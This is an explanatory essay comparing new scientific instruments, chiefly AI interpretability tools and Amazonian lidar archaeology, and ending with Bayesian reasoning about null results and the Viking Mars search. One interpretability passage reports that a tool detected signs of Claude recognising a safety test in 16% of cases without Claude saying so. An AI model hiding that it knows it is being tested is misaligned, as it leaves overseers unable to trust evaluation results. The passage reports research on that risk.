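# When a new instrument overturns a settled view, and what interpretability tools might overturn

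## Instruments, settled views and the inside of a neural network

A scientific instrument is a device or procedure that turns something unobserved into a signal that people can read. Telescopes and blood tests are instruments in this sense, and so are statistical methods that find patterns in recordings. Most new instruments add detail to what a field already believes. Occasionally one produces a reading that contradicts what specialists believe, and they have to revise the belief or reject the reading. Which they should do depends on how well people have tested the belief and how well they understand the instrument. Researchers now face this question with artificial neural networks, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have built instruments for looking inside these networks but disagree about what the readings mean, including whether anyone can understand a single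 unit of a network on its own.

### Settled views and what can happen to them

A settled view is a claim that most specialists rely on without retesting it, whether or not they have strong evidence for it. Physicists of the early 1950s assumed that nature preserves parity, meaning that the mirror image of any physical process behaves just as the process itself does. In 1956 Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee asked whether anyone had tested this for the weak nuclear force, which is responsible for radioactive decay. Nobody had, and when a team led by Chien-Shiung Wu did, it found that the weak force violates parity. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind*, a 2025 history of such episodes, contrasts untested assumptions like this one with the existence of quarks, which specialists also rely on but which decades of experiments support.

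A reversal occurs when specialists abandon a settled view and accept a claim incompatible with it, so a discovery alone is not enough. According to Scientific American, particle physics has had no sweeping reversal since physicists abandoned parity conservation, because quarks, gluons and neutrino oscillations were new phenomena that refuted no earlier belief. The neutrino example is debatable, since oscillation requires neutrinos to have mass and the standard theory had given them none. Still, the broader observation seems right: apart from cases of political interference, reversals come mostly in young fields that are only just building instruments powerful enough to test their starting assumptions.

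A new instrument can affect a settled view in four ways. One is to reverse it, as in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the aether, the medium thought to carry light, and did not detect it.

A new instrument can leave a settled view in place but change how often or how widely it is thought to hold. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, knew from its models' written reasoning that they sometimes recognise a safety test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that converts a model's internal numbers into sentences. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, those sentences showed signs of such recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested.

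A new instrument can confirm a settled view. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, listed among the company's findings that Claude plans its rhymes ahead when it writes poetry. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a different tool that detected the planned rhyme word at the start of the line. When researchers swapped that word for another inside the model, the whole line changed.

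An instrument can also give misleading results. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an old Atari games console and tested it on three games, removing one transistor at a time. Each transistor does a small generic job, such as forming part of an adder, but removing certain transistors stopped one game and left the other two running. This suggested that the chip contained a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the apparent specialisation came from testing only three games.

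One tool can produce more than one of these outcomes. Anthropic's sentence-writing tool sometimes produces false details, and in one case it described a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. The signs of test recognition could be false too, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, so the tool does not produce them everywhere. It may still be responding to text that looks like a test rather than to any recognition in the model. Anthropic recommends corroborating the tool's readings with independent methods.

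### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation that uses fixed numbers, called weights, set by training. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose the inputs are 2 and −1, the weights 0.5 and 3, and the constant 4. The sum is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. With a constant of 1, the sum would be −1 and the output 0. The neuron's output is called its activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers have computed.

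Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs through all the layers at that token's position. Layers do not replace the stream. They read it and add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of the field. If h₀ is the starting vector and h with a subscript ℓ the stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

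h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attentionℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The second term, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, works on each position separately, and it is where the neurons are. In its classic form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is the simple function described above. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Each column of W₂ holds the vector which that neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. Many recent models use a gated variant in which activations can be negative as well as positive. Because everything is addition, the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus all that the earlier layers have written, and researchers can ask what each component contributed.

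After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. Because of such neurons, many researchers look for features in directions, which are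 combinations of neurons in fixed proportions. They also suspect, for the same reason, that networks represent more features than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah considered several definitions and found fault with most. Defining a feature as a property that people can articulate excludes features that humans do not understand. If any function of the input counts, a detector for "car or cat" is as good a feature as a detector for cars, and the idea of an arbitrary mixture loses its meaning. For Barez and colleagues, a structure counts as a feature only if it matches a concept and also causally affects how the model expresses that concept. A dispute over whether neurons are understandable can therefore depend partly on what each side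 accepts as a feature.

### Four kinds of tool

Interpretability is the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. Its instruments are mostly software, and four kinds matter most.

A probe tests whether an outside observer can recover a chosen property from a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a small classifier that receives the activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and learns to label the word's part of speech, such as determiner, noun or verb. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. Unlike a thermometer, though, a probe is trained, and a sufficiently complex one can memorise the task, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Even when the accuracy does reflect the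 model, it shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use.

A learned dictionary represents an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large list of directions. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns the list from examples. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each entry means. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same activity can also be decomposed in other ways.

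In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The researcher may switch a neuron off, add a direction to the residual stream, or copy in a value from another prompt (activation patching).

A lens translates the state of a middle layer into a ranked list of words. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to that state, as if the calculation had ended there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's 2026 announcement, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Layers encode things differently, and the J-lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the final one, averaged over a thousand prompts. The resulting list contains words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

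These tools support stronger claims when used together. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens ranked "Soccer" first, and Claude answered soccer. The "Soccer" pattern might have accompanied the answer without affecting it. The researchers then replaced it with a "Rugby" pattern of equal strength, and Claude answered rugby, so the pattern did affect the answer. The experiment doesn't show how the model chose soccer in the first place, and Hu and colleagues warn in general against treating proof that a component has an effect as proof of what it does.

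### Hidden ground and hidden meaning

Trees hide the forest floor, so archaeologists need an instrument such as lidar, which scans with laser pulses, to map it from the air. The measurements do not exist until the aircraft has flown. Anyone who doubts the resulting map can walk to the place and dig.

Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can inspect every part of it. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists what this access allows. Researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to the same neurons in the same condition. They can read every connection and its strength and set any unit to any value, and colleagues elsewhere can repeat their experiments on identical copies. Neuroscientists don't have this kind of access to brains, and outside researchers often don't have it to neural networks, because companies keep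 the weights of many leading models private.

The meaning of the numbers remains hidden. Olah compares the task to reverse engineering a computer program without its variable names. The engineer can see all of the memory but must work out which parts belong together and what they represent. The Atari chip shows that even a complete record may not reveal how a system works. Jonas and Kording had the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every wire. Standard neuroscience methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not recover what any student of computer engineering learns about such a chip, that it repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

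Lidar supplies new measurements, whereas an interpretability tool interprets numbers that anyone with access to the network could already print out, so the assumptions of the tool's designer directly affect the result. Hu and colleagues start from this principle and advise researchers to ask, before drawing any conclusion, how much of it depends on the way they measured. Vocabulary is a further constraint, because a lens can only return words. Barez and colleagues note that a network may hold concepts that have no natural human description.

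Archaeologists can sometimes settle a doubtful reading by digging. For a neural network, the closest substitute is to test predictions. A claim about what a neuron means implies how it will respond to untried inputs and how the output will change when someone alters the neuron. Olah and colleagues made a similar point about circuits, which are small groups of connected features. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Such tests need few resources and can be repeated exactly, which gives the study of networks an advantage over archaeology. It also means that specialists who disagree about a network open to all of them seldom do so because they lack data.

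### The microscope and the brain scan

People in the field have long compared their tools to older instruments. *Zoom In* opens with the microscope, and argues that it not only sharpened existing zoology but also gave biologists a new kind of object to study, the cell, and with it a new science. Olah and colleagues proposed that close study of neurons and their connections might do the same for neural networks. They also took some comfort from the microscope's slow start, since by their account it languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings in *Micrographia*. OpenAI, where they worked, used the name Microscope for a website that displays every neuron of several vision models. The Decoder was still calling Anthropic's tools an "AI microscope" in July 2026.

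Amodei prefers to compare interpretability to medical imaging. His essay sets the goal of an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would be very likely to reveal whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has a weakness in its safeguards. He bets strongly that interpretability will reach this goal within five to ten years.

A microscope can be useful to someone who has no idea what is on the slide, but a diagnostic scan is useful because doctors already know what healthy tissue looks like and have compared many earlier scans with what surgery or autopsy later found. A clean scan from an MRI for AI could not reassure anyone until researchers had scanned many models known from other evidence to be deceptive or honest. Brain research gives another reason for caution. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a decade of major advances in recording brain activity has not produced a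 theory of how that activity gives rise to intelligent behaviour.

*Zoom In* includes an episode that tempers the microscope analogy. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form in much the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues cite Schwann in defence of bold conjecture, before offering three conjectures about networks. But his case also shows that an instrument can help its user answer some questions more than others, since Schwann could see cells well enough to be right about what they were and was still wrong about where they came from.

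## The Amazon before and after lidar

For much of the twentieth century, most archaeologists believed that the Amazon rainforest had never supported large, settled societies, but hardly any believe it now. That view had already lost most of its defenders by 2011, when archaeologists first used lidar, a form of airborne laser mapping, in the Amazon lowlands. Lidar mainly changed specialists' estimates of how large the ancient sites were and how many remain to be found.

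### Why the forest seemed nearly empty

The archaeologist Betty Meggers gave the best-known version of the older view in a 1954 article and in her book *Amazonia: Man and Culture in a Counterfeit Paradise* (1971). According to such views, as described in *Stable isotope evidence for pre-colonial maize agriculture and animal management* (Hermenegildo, Prümers and colleagues, 2025), people could do well on the floodplains, where they fished and grew manioc, but the forest between the rivers had poor soil and little protein and could feed only small, scattered groups. That upland forest, known as terra firme, covers about 95% of Amazonia. Meggers estimated that the region could support between 0.2 and 1 person per square kilometre.

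Few visible ruins contradicted this. The Maya left stone temples, but Amazonian builders worked in earth, and trees later covered most of what they built. Archaeologists found earthworks mostly on foot, in places that were easy to reach. According to *Landscape-scale spatial variations of pre-Columbian anthropogenic disturbances at three ring ditch sites*, a study from French Guiana, this long encouraged the idea that people had settled mainly along large rivers and coasts. That idea also discouraged searches that might have refuted it. De Souza and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-Columbian earth-builders settled along the entire southern rim of the Amazon*, blame the idea for archaeologists' neglect of terra firme.

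Prejudice also played a part. Early in his career, the French archaeologist Stéphen Rostain flew over French Guiana in an ultralight plane and saw mounds laid out like a chessboard. Others told him the mounds must be natural, or the work of colonial prisoners or slaves, he recalls in Mongabay's *Indigenous myths reveal Amazon's past truths* (2025).

A narrower version of the view lasted into the lidar era. *Sparse Pre-Columbian Human Habitation in Western Amazonia* (McMichael and colleagues, 2012) describes a search of 247 soil cores, taken at 55 sites across three million square kilometres, for charcoal and phytoliths, the microscopic silica bodies that remain when a plant decays. Natural fires are rare in these forests, so charcoal suggests people, and phytoliths can reveal crops or clearings. River bluffs in the central Amazon had plenty of charcoal. Upland soils near Iquitos in Peru and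 in the Brazilian state of Acre had little, and maize was found at only one upland site, in another area. None of the cores contained pottery, stone tools or enriched soil. The team concluded that small, shifting groups had occupied most of the western forests it studied.

That is one site for every 55,000 square kilometres. According to Mongabay's *Experts dispute recent study that claims little impact by pre-Columbian tribes* (2012), twenty researchers objected in a letter to *Science* that many of the sites lay close together and that phytoliths are a poor test for Amazonian farming, because Brazil nut trees produce none and manioc produces few. Critics also asked why the paper did not mention the hundreds of earthworks recorded in the region. Dolores Piperno, a co-author, replied that none of the samples came from the known earthwork zones and that the team had not extrapolated to all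 of western Amazonia, although the paper's title suggests a broader claim.

### What had changed before lidar

Contrary evidence had been accumulating for decades. In the 1960s the geographer William Denevan described the earthworks of the Llanos de Mojos, a seasonally flooded savannah in Bolivia about the size of England. He later estimated its past population density at two people per square kilometre, twice the top of Meggers's range. In 2000 Clark Erickson argued that people had built a landscape-scale fishery on the same savannah. Anna Roosevelt studied the large mounds of Marajó Island, at the mouth of the Amazon. On the upper Xingu, in southern Amazonia, Michael Heckenberger's team used excavation and aerial images to map ancient settlements of up to 50 hectares, with ditches, plazas and roads up to 40 metres wide.

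Patches of dark, fertile soil known as terra preta were another kind of evidence, since they form where people live and discard their waste for a long time. They also weakened the argument from poor soils, because people who can make fertile soil are not limited to the soil they find. Some researchers doubted that people had made terra preta. Lombardo, Arroyo-Kalin and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence confirms an anthropic origin of Amazonian Dark Earths*, replied to one challenge that the dark soil at the disputed site is full of pottery and consists largely of artificial mounds and pits. The challengers' soil sampling had missed this.

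Ranchers and soy farmers accidentally exposed further evidence when they cleared forest in and around Acre, revealing large, geometric ditched enclosures that archaeologists call geoglyphs. Researchers found the first earthworks in Acre in 1977, and they knew of 60 by 2003, 200 by 2009 and almost 1,300 by 2024, nearly all of them on deforested land (Pärssinen, Kalliola and colleagues, 2026, *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia*). Many are on terra firme, where the older view held that the population was too small to supply the workforce that dug them.

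Rostain dates the turn against Meggers's theory to the late 1970s, when anthropologists such as William Balée and Philippe Descola rejected it. In the Mongabay interview, he calls this the first of three revolutions, followed by a surge of research between 2000 and 2015 and then by lidar. Rostain took part in these events and is hardly neutral, but his opponents' writings support the chronology. In 2012, McMichael and colleagues accepted that dense and complex settlements had existed in eastern Amazonia and on the river bluffs of the central Amazon, and they marked the Bolivian savannah on their map as a major archaeological area.

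### How a laser maps the ground under trees

An airborne lidar fires a hundred thousand or more laser pulses per second and times their reflections. If a reflection arrives after time t, the surface that produced it lies at a distance

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two allows for the journey there and back. Pärssinen and colleagues flew at about 1,125 metres. From that height a reflection from the ground takes 7.5 millionths of a second. A reflection from leaves 30 metres above the ground arrives a fifth of a millionth of a second sooner, and the sensor can tell the two apart.

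Each pulse spreads into a small disc on its way down, so leaves may reflect part of it while the rest passes through a gap. One pulse can therefore produce several returns. The last return is the most likely to come from the ground, though under thick foliage it may come from a low branch. Software discards the earlier returns, removes points that stick up from their surroundings, and fills the spaces between the remaining points by interpolation. The result is a terrain model, typically with one height for every half-metre square. Analysts then light the model on screen from chosen angles, so that even a low bank casts a shadow.

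Lidar works less well where the canopy is dense. Pärssinen and colleagues estimated that too few points reached the ground to show an ordinary earthwork in 42% of the western part of their survey and 55% of the eastern part. Large enclosures with deep ditches were easier to detect, and would have been invisible in only 11% of the western part and 18% of the eastern part.

### Known places that turned out to be larger

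*Lidar reveals pre-Hispanic low-density urbanism in the Bolivian Amazon* (Prümers, Jaimes Betancourt and colleagues, 2022) reports a helicopter lidar survey of six parts of the Llanos de Mojos, totalling 204 square kilometres. The team chose areas where archaeologists already knew of large settlements of the Casarabe culture, which lasted from about 500 to 1400 CE. Earlier fieldwork and remote sensing had located 189 monumental sites, 273 smaller ones and 957 kilometres of canals and causeways.

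The team mapped two large sites and 24 smaller ones within the scanned areas. Archaeologists had known of only 15 of the smaller sites. They had known of the two large ones, Cotoca and Landívar, but not that they covered 147 and 315 hectares. The scans revealed concentric moats and ramparts, causeways running for kilometres and earthen pyramids up to 22 metres tall. The team calculated that the core of Cotoca contains ten times as much earth as the largest structure at Tiwanaku, the capital of an Andean state of the same period.

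The correction was greater in Ecuador's Upano Valley. The priest Pedro Porras excavated its main mound and published a book on the site in the 1970s, and Rostain began digging there in 1996. After seven years in the field, he thought the site had dozens of mounds, perhaps a hundred. In 2015 Ecuador's heritage institute commissioned a lidar survey of 300 square kilometres. Rostain, Dorison and colleagues (2024), in *Two thousand years of garden urbanism in the Upper Amazon*, used the data to map a landscape of platforms, plazas and straight roads. Scientific American's *Ancient Amazon Civilization Developed Unique Form of ‘Garden Urbanism’* reports more than 6,000 platforms in 15 urban centres.

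Those platforms would be hard to interpret without the earlier digging. At Kilamope, one of two sites that Rostain's team excavated in detail, they uncovered the remains of a house on top of a mound, and they obtained almost 70 radiocarbon dates from the region. The team also had to rule out lookalikes, including natural hillocks, some with flat tops, left by collapses of the nearby Sangay volcano, and marks left by modern roads, fields and ponds. They compared every candidate with satellite images from several dates and consulted land-registry maps. The excavations also showed that later groups had reused abandoned mounds, so the 6,000 platforms may not all have been in use at the same time.

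### From narrow strips to a whole region

In Bolivia and Ecuador, researchers scanned compact areas and reported what they found. Two later studies used scans of narrow strips spread over much greater distances, and their best-known numbers are extrapolations.

*More than 10,000 pre-Columbian earthworks are still hidden throughout Amazonia* (Peripato, Levis and colleagues, 2023) describes 24 previously unreported earthworks found in lidar data originally collected to estimate the forest's biomass. The data covered 5,315 square kilometres, or 0.08% of the basin. Extrapolating the density of earthworks in that area to all of Amazonia gives more than 41,000. The team considered this method too crude because the builders had not spread evenly across the basin, so they fitted a statistical model to the 24 discoveries and 937 earthworks already on record.

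A place may have no recorded earthwork because nobody built one or because nobody has found it, and the model tries to separate these possibilities. Let λ(s) be the expected number of earthworks per square kilometre at place s, estimated from climate, soil and terrain. Let p(s) be the probability that researchers have already found an earthwork at s, estimated from conditions such as the distance to a road. The expected number still undiscovered is then

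N = ∫ λ(s) [1 − p(s)] ds

summed over the whole basin. The model puts N between 10,272 and 23,648, with 95% probability.

That interval assumes that the model is right. Records of known sites can separate λ from p only if the conditions that attracted ancient builders differ from those that attract modern searchers. These conditions may overlap, since people today also prefer dry, fertile ground for roads and farms. The model also predicts that earthworks are sparse in most of the basin. Across almost 80% of Amazonia, it gives each square kilometre at most a 1% chance of containing one.

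Pärssinen and colleagues designed their flights to look for earthworks. In June 2024 they flew 4,430 kilometres over the states of Acre and Amazonas, scanning a strip one kilometre wide, and found 432 earthworks, only 36 of them already on record. On cleared land around Rio Branco, the capital of Acre, they found 156, compared with 30 in their own earlier search of satellite images. Even with no trees in the way, the satellite images did not show most of the earthworks, especially low banks without ditches.

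Their estimate for the whole region starts from six parallel strips, ten kilometres apart. Near Rio Branco, the strips contained 307 usable earthworks. Since the strips covered a tenth of that block of land, the team multiplied by ten and got 3,070. They assumed the same average for six other blocks of similar size, which gave about 21,500, and added some 2,300 for a sparser periphery, for a total of 23,760. In a second calculation, they multiplied the satellite counts by five and assumed that earthworks are as dense under forest as on cleared land, which gave 29,500.

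Multiplying by ten within one block is ordinary sampling, and it is fairly safe because the lines are evenly spaced. Extrapolating from one block to seven is much less reliable. Satellite-based estimates for single blocks range from 52% below the assumed average to 160% above it, so the two totals agree partly because errors cancel. The estimate is also high compared with that of Peripato and colleagues, whose maximum for all of Amazonia is about the same as the minimum for this one region, less than 3% of the basin. But the studies do not cover exactly the same kinds of earthwork, and the 2023 model's estimate may be too low because most of its data came from sites found without lidar.

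### From earthworks to people

Pärssinen and colleagues go on to propose that 1.25 to 3 million people lived in the region between 100 and 300 CE. They attribute 16,660 of the estimated earthworks to a culture that they call the Aquiry, assume that between 25% and 60% were in use at once, and allow 300 people for each:

16,660 × 0.25 × 300 ≈ 1.25 million

16,660 × 0.60 × 300 ≈ 3 million

The figure of 300 comes from a 2009 estimate of the population needed to build and maintain one enclosure. The team checked it against later villages in the same area, which had about 12 mounds each. A village had about 300 inhabitants if each mound supported a longhouse of 25 people. If each mound supported only one family, a village had about 60, and the regional total drops to between 250,000 and 600,000, which the team considers very unlikely.

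A larger difficulty is that the team itself describes the enclosures as ceremonial and political centres where nobody lived permanently, so counting them is not the same as counting communities. *Predicting the geographic distribution of ancient Amazonian archaeological sites with machine learning* (2023) cites an estimate that an average geoglyph took 8,000 workdays to dig, so 80 people could have finished one in 100 days. A community of 300 could have built several in a generation and used them all, in which case the calculation counts the same people several times.

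The dating evidence is also limited. Of the 235 Aquiry enclosures in the parallel strips, 115 are banks without ditches. Nobody had dated free-standing banks of this kind, and the team assigned them to the Aquiry by their shape. Without them, the population estimate would fall by nearly half.

Research on the Casarabe culture illustrates how loosely monuments constrain population estimates. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* (Hirst, Singarayer and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much earth the culture's builders moved within an area of 5,020 square kilometres, and how fast people with digging sticks could have moved it. Spread over a thousand years, the work required a population of only about 9,400, but the land could have supplied maize and firewood for as many as 334,000.

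To narrow the gap, the team simulated households that farmed, had children and founded new settlements, under 40 sets of assumptions. Ten of these produced roughly as many settlements as the 119 known mounds, with populations from 3,000 to 200,000. The team chose a range of 10,000 to 100,000, based partly on judgement, for instance that a few thousand people would not have put in so much effort.

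Even the low end of the estimate, two people per square kilometre, is above Meggers's maximum for Amazonia. The conclusion that this area held more people than the older theory allowed therefore holds, even though the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten. But Hirst and colleagues warn against applying their figures elsewhere, because the fertile young sediments and the mixture of forest and savannah are unusual in Amazonia. They add that the thousand-year span is based on dates from three mounds. The Aquiry estimate implies a comparable density, about 7 to 16 people per square kilometre, across an area 36 times as large.

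### People who left no earthworks

Lidar maps the shape of the ground, so it cannot detect people who moved little earth. Prümers and colleagues acknowledge that there may also have been Casarabe hamlets without mounds, which their survey could not have recorded. Dark earths are widespread in central Amazonia, where enclosures are uncommon, and Peripato and colleagues suspect that floods have buried small features beside the rivers there. Lidar also doesn't show what people ate. In *Maize monoculture supported pre-Columbian urbanism in southwestern Amazonia*, Lombardo, Hilbert and colleagues (2025) used maize phytoliths found throughout Casarabe fields and ponds to establish how the Casarabe farmed. The 2012 soil survey had relied on the same kind of evidence.

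Palaeoecologists, who reconstruct past environments from soils and lake beds, still find forests that people used only lightly. *Long‐term fire and vegetation change in northwestern Amazonia* (2022) reports little charcoal and no sign of crops or large clearings at three sites. *Past Fire and Vegetation Change in the Hyperdiverse Forests* (2024) describes low-level human activity in five regions of the Ecuadorian Amazon, with maize at a single lake. These studies sample only a few points in a vast area, but some lidar results agree with them.

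Pärssinen and colleagues flew two lidar lines, about 800 kilometres in total, over the upland between the Purus and Juruá rivers and detected no earthworks there. They also found none along 200 kilometres north of the Purus. They write that either the forest was too dense or there was nothing on the flight lines. Based on the team's tests elsewhere in the survey, the canopy would have hidden a large enclosure on less than a fifth of the ground. The lack of finds is therefore fair evidence that large enclosures are rare in that upland, but not that few people lived there.

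In their *Response to comment by McMichael, Piperno and Bush* (2015), Clement and co-authors agreed with their critics that people had altered some parts of Amazonia more than others, but disagreed about how much of the western forest had been altered.

### The word "urban"

Whether any of these places was a city depends partly on definition. Archaeologists use the term low-density urbanism for sprawling settlements with monuments at the centre and houses spread among fields. Prümers and colleagues apply it to the Casarabe sites because they fall into four ranks of size and elaboration, and causeways connect the lesser sites to the greater ones. Yet by Hirst and colleagues' lowest estimate, the average mound had fewer than 100 inhabitants.

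Pärssinen and colleagues extend the term further, to ceremonial enclosures without residents. They compare these with Inca centres where the authorities temporarily gathered guests, and they concede that scholars do not agree on what urbanism means. They also point out that most towns in fifteenth-century Germany had between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants. Rostain, whose own paper has "urbanism" in its title, told Mongabay that he would never use the phrase "lost city", which newspapers used for the Upano discoveries. More flights are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because scholars can agree on what a map shows and still define urbanism differently.

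### What became of each claim

Specialists rejected the claim that Amazonian environments could not support large, settled societies mainly because of evidence from excavations, soils and aerial images. Lidar made that conclusion harder to doubt. Specialists also abandoned the belief that terra firme contained no great monuments, at least for the southwest, mostly because of deforestation and satellite images.

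Nearly all of the change in scale came from lidar. Archaeologists would not have counted 6,000 platforms in the Upano Valley on foot, and the fivefold increase on cleared land in Acre came from comparing lidar with satellite images of the same ground. These results expanded the known extent of something that archaeologists already accepted. Rostain was shocked by the size of the Upano site, but he had known for years that it was huge and had an extensive road network.

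Lidar has only partly overturned the claim that western Amazonia was sparsely settled. Prümers and colleagues wrote that their results "put to rest" the arguments for it, and cited the 2012 soil survey as an example. That overstates their results, because the 204 square kilometres they surveyed lie in a savannah that McMichael and colleagues had already marked as a major archaeological area. The flights over Acre provide stronger evidence against the claim. McMichael's team had found little charcoal in their cores from that state, but part of it now appears to be among the most densely built areas in Amazonia. Sparse settlement is therefore a poor description of much of the southwest, but it remains plausible for the northwest and for the upland beyond the Purus.

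The total population of Amazonia is still uncertain. Before the 2026 survey, the widely accepted estimate had already risen from 1.5–2 million to 5–10 million. If there really were 300 people per Aquiry earthwork on average, the estimate may have to rise again. More flights can improve the count of earthworks, but archaeologists will have to dig to learn when people used them and how many people shared each one.

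## When finding nothing is evidence of absence

When lidar finds no earthworks under thick canopy, either nobody built any there or the laser missed them. Any search that finds nothing leaves the same doubt. How much a null result should lower someone's belief that something is there depends on the search's detection power, which is the probability that the search would have found it if it were there.

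### How far belief should fall

Call the detection power d, and let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing is present. A search can come back empty because the thing is present and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). It can also come back empty because the thing is absent, which has probability 1 − p, assuming that the search never raises a false alarm. The probability that the thing is present after all is the share of misses in the total:

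P(present | not found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.3. After a weak search with d = 0.05, the formula gives 0.285 / 0.985, so belief falls only from 30% to 29%. After a thorough search with d = 0.9, it gives 0.03 / 0.73, so belief falls to 4%.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because a null result multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − d. If the search has a false-alarm rate f, the multiplier becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f). This is the likelihood ratio of the null result, which is its probability if the thing is there divided by its probability if it isn't.

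By the formula, failing to find evidence counts against a claim whenever d is above the false-alarm rate. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, asks when such a failure counts against a claim, a form of reasoning common in astronomy, archaeology, biology and medicine. A LessWrong post, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, defends part of the popular saying in its title by observing that the update shrinks towards nothing as the chance of finding evidence approaches zero.

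However, a search cannot supply p. Ecologists who fail to find a rare or invasive species often want to know the probability that it was truly absent. According to *Calculating the probability of absence using the Credible Interval Value* (2011), calculating that probability requires a Bayesian view of probability, which starts from a belief held before the survey. Two ecologists with different starting beliefs will reach different probabilities, but if they agree on d, they should agree on how much the survey changed the odds.

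Repeating a search with the same instrument helps less than it seems to, because the searches may share a blind spot. If two searches are independent, finding nothing in both multiplies the odds by (1 − d)². But suppose there is an 80% chance that the instrument works, with d = 0.95, and a 20% chance that it cannot detect the thing at all. If the initial probability that the thing is present is 30%, one null result lowers it to about 9%. A second lowers it only to 8%, and further repetitions barely lower it more, because they cannot rule out that the instrument is unable to detect the thing.

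Many settled views that were later overturned rested on an overestimate of d. Nobody had tested whether the weak force conserves parity, so d was zero, and it was low for surveys of the Amazon on foot. In both cases, specialists treated a lack of reports as if an effective search had found nothing. Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the aether deserved much more weight, because their apparatus was sensitive enough to register the effect they expected.

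### Viking's search for organic matter

In 1976 NASA landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars, thousands of kilometres apart. Each carried three experiments to detect signs of living microbes and an instrument to detect organic matter, the carbon compounds that make up living things but also occur in meteorites. The instrument heated soil to up to 500 °C, separated the gases released, and identified them by the masses of their molecules and fragments.

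Scientists had good reason to expect organic matter whether or not Mars had life. *Permeation of photochemically-generated gaseous chlorine dioxide on Mars* estimates that about a million kilograms of meteorites, comets and dust fall on the planet each year, with an assumed carbon content of more than 10%. The instrument could detect organic compounds at parts per billion. It detected two simple chlorine compounds, chloromethane and dichloromethane, at about that level, but the team attributed them to contamination from Earth. It found no organic matter that the team accepted as Martian.

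This null result outweighed the life experiments, some of which had looked positive. In one, soil given a radioactively labelled nutrient solution had released labelled carbon dioxide, as it would if it contained microbes. Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2025), in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, quote the project scientist, Gerald Soffen: "That's the ballgame. No organics. No life." The National Academies' *Detection of Evidence of Earlier Life* describes the null result as a severe blow to the prospect of life on Mars.

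Klaus Biemann, who led the organic analysis, had considered detection power. *The Implications and Limitations of the Findings of the Viking Organic Analysis* (Biemann, 1979) reports tests on Antarctic soil and on the Murchison meteorite, which is rich in carbon compounds. The instrument would have detected 100 to 1,000 times less than those samples contained, so d was high for soil like them. Biemann also listed substances that the instrument might miss, such as highly cross-linked polymers.

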